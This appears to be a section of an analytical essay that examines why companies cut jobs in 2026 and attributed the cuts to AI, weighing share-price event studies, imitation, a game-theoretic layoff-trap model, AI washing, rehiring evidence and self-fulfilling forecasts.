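The broadest evidence comes from an event study, which compares share prices just before and after news. Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh and his colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by listed American companies over five years. In *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, Ma (2026) writes that the average return on news of AI layoffs was close to zero, and that returns were negative or close to zero in more than half the cases. He names Block as an exception.

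CNBC tracked 23 S&P 500 companies that had tied layoffs to AI, and 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price by 15 May, according to briefs.co's *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). Those 13 had fallen by an average of about 25 percent. Salesforce was down about 32 percent and Nike about 35 percent.

The tally in TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥* (2026) is too weak to show that cutting costs with AI has become "box-office poison", the possibility raised in its headline. If each share had been equally likely to rise or fall, 13 or more of the 23 would have fallen about a third of the time. The average loss leaves out the ten companies whose shares did not fall. The periods measured also differ in length, and software shares were falling for other reasons, so much of the fall in Salesforce's shares may have been unrelated to its layoffs.

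CNBC's list, like Duarte's, is far short of the majority that the middle reading of the forecast requires. Its 23 companies would be less than 5 percent of the S&P 500 even if all were in the index, and at least one, the freelance marketplace Fiverr, is not. Some, including Salesforce, made their announcements before Dorsey's letter.

With an average return near zero, a chief executive can't expect to repeat the jump in Block's share price by copying its announcement. This may be partly because share prices respond to surprises. Few people expected a growing company to dismiss two-fifths of its staff, but by the summer 10 percent cuts that companies linked to AI were familiar. The average also means that investors seldom punished companies for such cuts, so an executive who wanted to make them anyway had little reason to fear a fall in the share price.

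### Copying when nobody knows what works

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field often grow more alike without growing more efficient, even though competition should weed out inefficient designs. Governments and powerful partners force some practices on them, and managers with the same training bring the same ideas to each new employer. When managers don't know which methods will produce the results they want, they also copy an organisation that looks successful. Copying takes less effort than working out the answer themselves and is easier to defend if it goes wrong. Consultants speed this up by selling the same few models to many clients.

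DiMaggio and Powell thought that the first organisations to adopt a practice usually want to perform better, while later ones increasingly want to look modern and well run, whether or not the practice suits them.

AI in 2026 fits their conditions well. Executives know the tools are powerful, but few can say how many people their company will need in two years. Block's share price made it look successful within hours, long before anyone could tell whether the company could run well with fewer people. If companies are strongly inclined to imitate each other, cuts attributed to AI could spread much faster than AI's real usefulness, including to companies that have barely begun to use it.

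In a December 2022 interview with Stanford's news service, Jeffrey Pfeffer, a professor at the university's business school, described that winter's technology layoffs as social contagion. He thought that Meta had probably hired too many people, but that it had plenty of money and did not need to dismiss them. He also argued that layoffs often fail to achieve their purpose, because companies pay severance, lose people they need and hire some of them back as contractors.

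Several large technology companies announced cuts within about three months that winter, so a wave of layoffs can move quickly through an industry. But companies that make cuts at the same time are usually responding to the same conditions. Interest rates had risen sharply in 2022, and online spending had slowed after the pandemic, which gave all these companies a reason to cut whether or not they were watching each other.

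The similar size of some 2026 cuts is weak evidence of imitation. Atlassian, Meta, FalconX and British American Tobacco each cut about 10 percent of their staff, though their businesses are very different. A company that assessed job by job what AI could do would rarely arrive at a tenth of its staff. Executives seem more likely to have chosen the number first, perhaps because other companies had chosen it, though it could equally have been a savings target.

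### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), dated four days after Dorsey's letter, quotes his forecast and offers an economic reason why many companies might cut jobs at once, even if they can all see that the result will hurt them. The paper argues that a company that replaces its staff keeps all the savings but bears only a fraction of the lost sales, because the dismissed workers were also customers of its rivals.

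The model has N identical companies in one industry. Replacing a worker saves a company *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The worker then has less to spend, so the industry loses ℓ in sales. This loss depends on the wage, the share of it the worker spent on the industry's products, and how much of the lost income a new job or benefits replace. The companies share the market equally, so each loses ℓ/N. A company therefore gains from a cut whenever *s* is greater than ℓ/N, but the companies gain as a group only if *s* is greater than ℓ.

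Suppose two companies can each save 10 by cutting staff, and each cut costs each company 8 in lost sales. The table uses these invented numbers to show the change in each company's profit.

| | B keeps its staff | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its staff** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −8, B: +2 |
| **A cuts** | A: +2, B: −8 | A: −6, B: −6 |

If B keeps its staff, A earns 2 by cutting and nothing by not cutting. If B cuts, A loses 6 by cutting as well and 8 by not cutting. Cutting leaves A better off by 2 in either case, and B faces the same choice, so both cut and each loses 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to cut wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

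In the full model, some jobs are harder to automate than others, so companies usually stop before they replace everyone. Each automates a share (*s* − ℓ/N)/*k* of its work, where *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Their combined profit would be highest if each automated a smaller share, (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. The gap widens as the number of competitors grows, because each company bears a smaller share of the damage it does. Of the remedies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, including a basic income and retraining, only a tax on each automated task closes the gap completely.

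The two-company example needs extreme conditions. It assumes that a worker paid 20, replaced by AI costing 10, had spent 16 at the two companies and found no other income afterwards. Real companies sell very little to their own former staff. In the paper's own, milder illustration, AI costs 30 percent of a wage, and workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30 percent of what they lose. Lost sales then come to 35 percent of a wage and savings to 70 percent, so every company benefits from some automation. But in an industry with many companies, they automate twice as much as would be best for them. By the model's equations, that excess leaves profits where they would have been with no cuts.

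Total income may not recover even if most dismissed workers find new jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a small labour market that starts with 250 positions. In the simulation, 94 percent of the people whom companies dismissed after AI arrived found work again at some point. Unemployment still rose by 4.1 percentage points, because they were competing for openings with other applicants and with AI, which cost 70 percent of a human wage. Even when dismissals were banned, AI reduced the number of people in work by 5, compared with 12 when companies could dismiss staff. These results are for an invented market and depend on the price its designers chose for AI.

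The model also leaves out much of what companies and customers do with the savings. The research firm Citrini described a similar scenario, in which AI layoffs cause a recession. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* criticises that scenario for ignoring what happens when services become cheaper and people buy more of them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume at first that owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry. When they relax this assumption, the problem shrinks but usually remains. They also concede that their measure understates what customers gain from cheaper products.

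The trap does not appear to be operating in 2026. Its distinctive sign would be profits falling as mass layoffs spread. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that too few workers have been displaced for the trap to take hold. US payrolls grew between February and November, and Block's adjusted profit rose after its cuts.

In the basic form of the trap, each company's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so the model doesn't explain copying. Block's announcement would have made no difference to anyone who already knew what AI could save. Rivals matter more in a later version of the model, where AI also raises output and a company that automates faster takes customers from the others. Kris Marszalek of Crypto.com seemed to fear something closer to this when he wrote that companies that didn't change immediately would fail.

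### The case for AI washing

Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned that some companies are AI washing their layoffs. OpenAI sells tools that employers say are replacing people, so he might be expected to accept their account, but he also has a reason to doubt it publicly because he would not want voters to blame AI for unemployment.

J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told The Daily Upside that AI washing "sounds better than regular layoffs" because it makes a company look innovative. Fifty-nine percent of hiring managers told Resume.org that their companies stressed AI for this reason. The developer Mo Bitar suggests another motive. Workers who think software could replace them may be slower to ask for a raise or change jobs, and Briggs told Axios that this made sense in the short term.

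The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, similarly argues that companies may be using AI to hide deeper causes of job cuts (Allwork.Space, 2026). Critics usually suggest that these companies hired too many people during the pandemic, as Block admits it did, face weak markets, as Coinbase did, or need money to pay for AI, as Meta did.

Goldman Sachs's analysts found evidence for the third cause. At companies that announced layoffs in 2025, capital spending, debt and interest costs grew faster than at others in their industries, and profit grew more slowly. Ma's team found that announcements of AI-related job cuts rose along with announcements of AI investment, and that some companies cut jobs before they invested, to free up money. Ma thinks managers who have spent heavily on AI feel pressure to show a return, and that cutting payroll is the quickest way to show one.

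The best reply is that cost pressure and AI can both cause the same layoff. Suppose weak sales would have led a company to cut 5 percent of its staff, but it cuts 12 percent because software can now handle many customer enquiries. AI would account for seven of the 12 percentage points, so it would be an exaggeration for the chief executive to blame AI for the whole cut and a mistake for a critic to dismiss it all as AI washing. Falling sales may also push a company to look for savings from AI that it had neglected when business was good.

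Pandemic over-hiring is also becoming a weaker explanation as time passes. According to Briggs, employment at large technology companies had fully returned to its long-run trend by May 2026. AI tools, meanwhile, were improving quickly. Ma's data cover five years of announcements, and in several of those years AI could do much less of an office worker's job, so his averages may be a poor guide to companies that cut staff in late 2026.

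This reply is persuasive for cuts to programming and some support jobs, but less so when a company can't name the work its software has taken over.

### Telling the causes apart

| Explanation | Where cuts should fall | What should happen afterwards | How far they should spread in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the work | Coding, support and other work AI does well | Jobs stay empty and output holds | Slowly outside technology |
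| Investors reward cuts | Listed companies with weak share prices | More cuts if shares rise, fewer if they don't | Fast, while the reward lasts |
| Imitation | Companies that compare themselves with Block, however little AI they use | Rehiring where AI can't do the work | Fast, in a wave |
| Layoff trap | Crowded industries with capable AI | Profits fall as customers lose income | To every company that saves by cutting |
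| AI washing | Companies with surplus staff, weak sales or large AI bills | Rehiring when business improves, unless the staff were surplus | As far as those problems reach |

Knowing which jobs a company cut helps in judging whether AI was the reason, but it is rarely enough. Technology companies hired many engineers during the pandemic, and engineering is also where AI helps most, so either over-hiring or real gains from AI could lead them to cut engineers. Internal records would be better evidence. If a company cut most deeply in teams that were already producing more with AI, its explanation would be believable. Equal cuts in every department would suggest a savings target.

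Rehiring is easier to observe. According to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026), Forrester says that 55 percent of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expects companies to quietly reverse half of those layoffs, using workers abroad or on lower pay. Hiring abroad, like British American Tobacco's outsourcing, saves money but doesn't show that a smaller team can do the work.

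In another survey, 52 percent of American and British workers had encountered colleagues who returned after AI displaced them, often asking for more money and security (International Business Times, *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way*, 2026). Hundreds of colleagues may know of the same returning employee, so this doesn't mean companies rehired half the people they dismissed. Even if companies rehired no one, that wouldn't prove AI had done the work, since they would have no reason to refill jobs they never needed.

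Fortune (2026) reports that Gartner found no correlation between workforce cuts and returns on AI investment. If AI had let companies cut staff without losing output, those that cut more should generally have seen higher returns. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst, described the layoffs as "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". By her account, companies were testing the technology and had not made the kind of structural change Dorsey predicted.

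Layoffs may even reduce what a company gets from AI. Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions* describes an analysis by Ma's team of millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Comments about AI became sharply more negative after companies announced AI layoffs, and companies whose staff disliked AI tended to be less productive. Employees who expect to lose their jobs to a tool have little reason to show managers how well it works. But a badly run company may have both unhappy staff and low productivity, so the link does not prove that disliking AI lowers productivity.

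### Could the forecast make itself come true?

In a 1948 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that comes true because people act on it. His example was a sound bank that fails after a rumour of its failure leads depositors to withdraw their money.

Dorsey's forecast could itself lead companies to cut jobs, even without evidence that AI can do the work. A director who hears that most companies will shrink within a year may ask the chief executive for a plan. Investors may start to treat a large staff as a sign of poor management, and an executive who already wanted to cut jobs can present the decision as keeping up with other companies.

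The comparison with a bank run has a weak point, though. Waiting is dangerous in a bank run because each withdrawal makes the bank less safe for everyone who still has money in it. A company that keeps its staff while others cut is in danger only if the cuts make those companies cheaper or better. If they don't, it can wait and hire some of the people the others dismissed.

There is little evidence that the forecast had this effect. Coinbase probably borrowed from Block, but it already had a reason to cut because the market was falling. The spring rise in AI-attributed cuts that followed Dorsey's letter did not last. If the pressure was supposed to come through investors, Ma's results suggest that they seldom rewarded companies much for cutting jobs.

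Executives' expectations did not clearly shift toward Dorsey's prediction either. In a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, published in early May, only 20 percent of 1,200 chief executives expected AI to reduce hiring, down from 46 percent in 2024, according to Axios. The question was about hiring, so some of the others may still have planned layoffs. But if Dorsey's forecast had persuaded most of them that companies were about to shrink, more would probably have expected to hire fewer people.

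Earnings calls could provide better evidence of whether the forecast itself led companies to cut jobs. If analysts began asking some companies why they had not made cuts like Block's, and those companies then cut more jobs than similar ones whose analysts never asked, the forecast probably had some influence.
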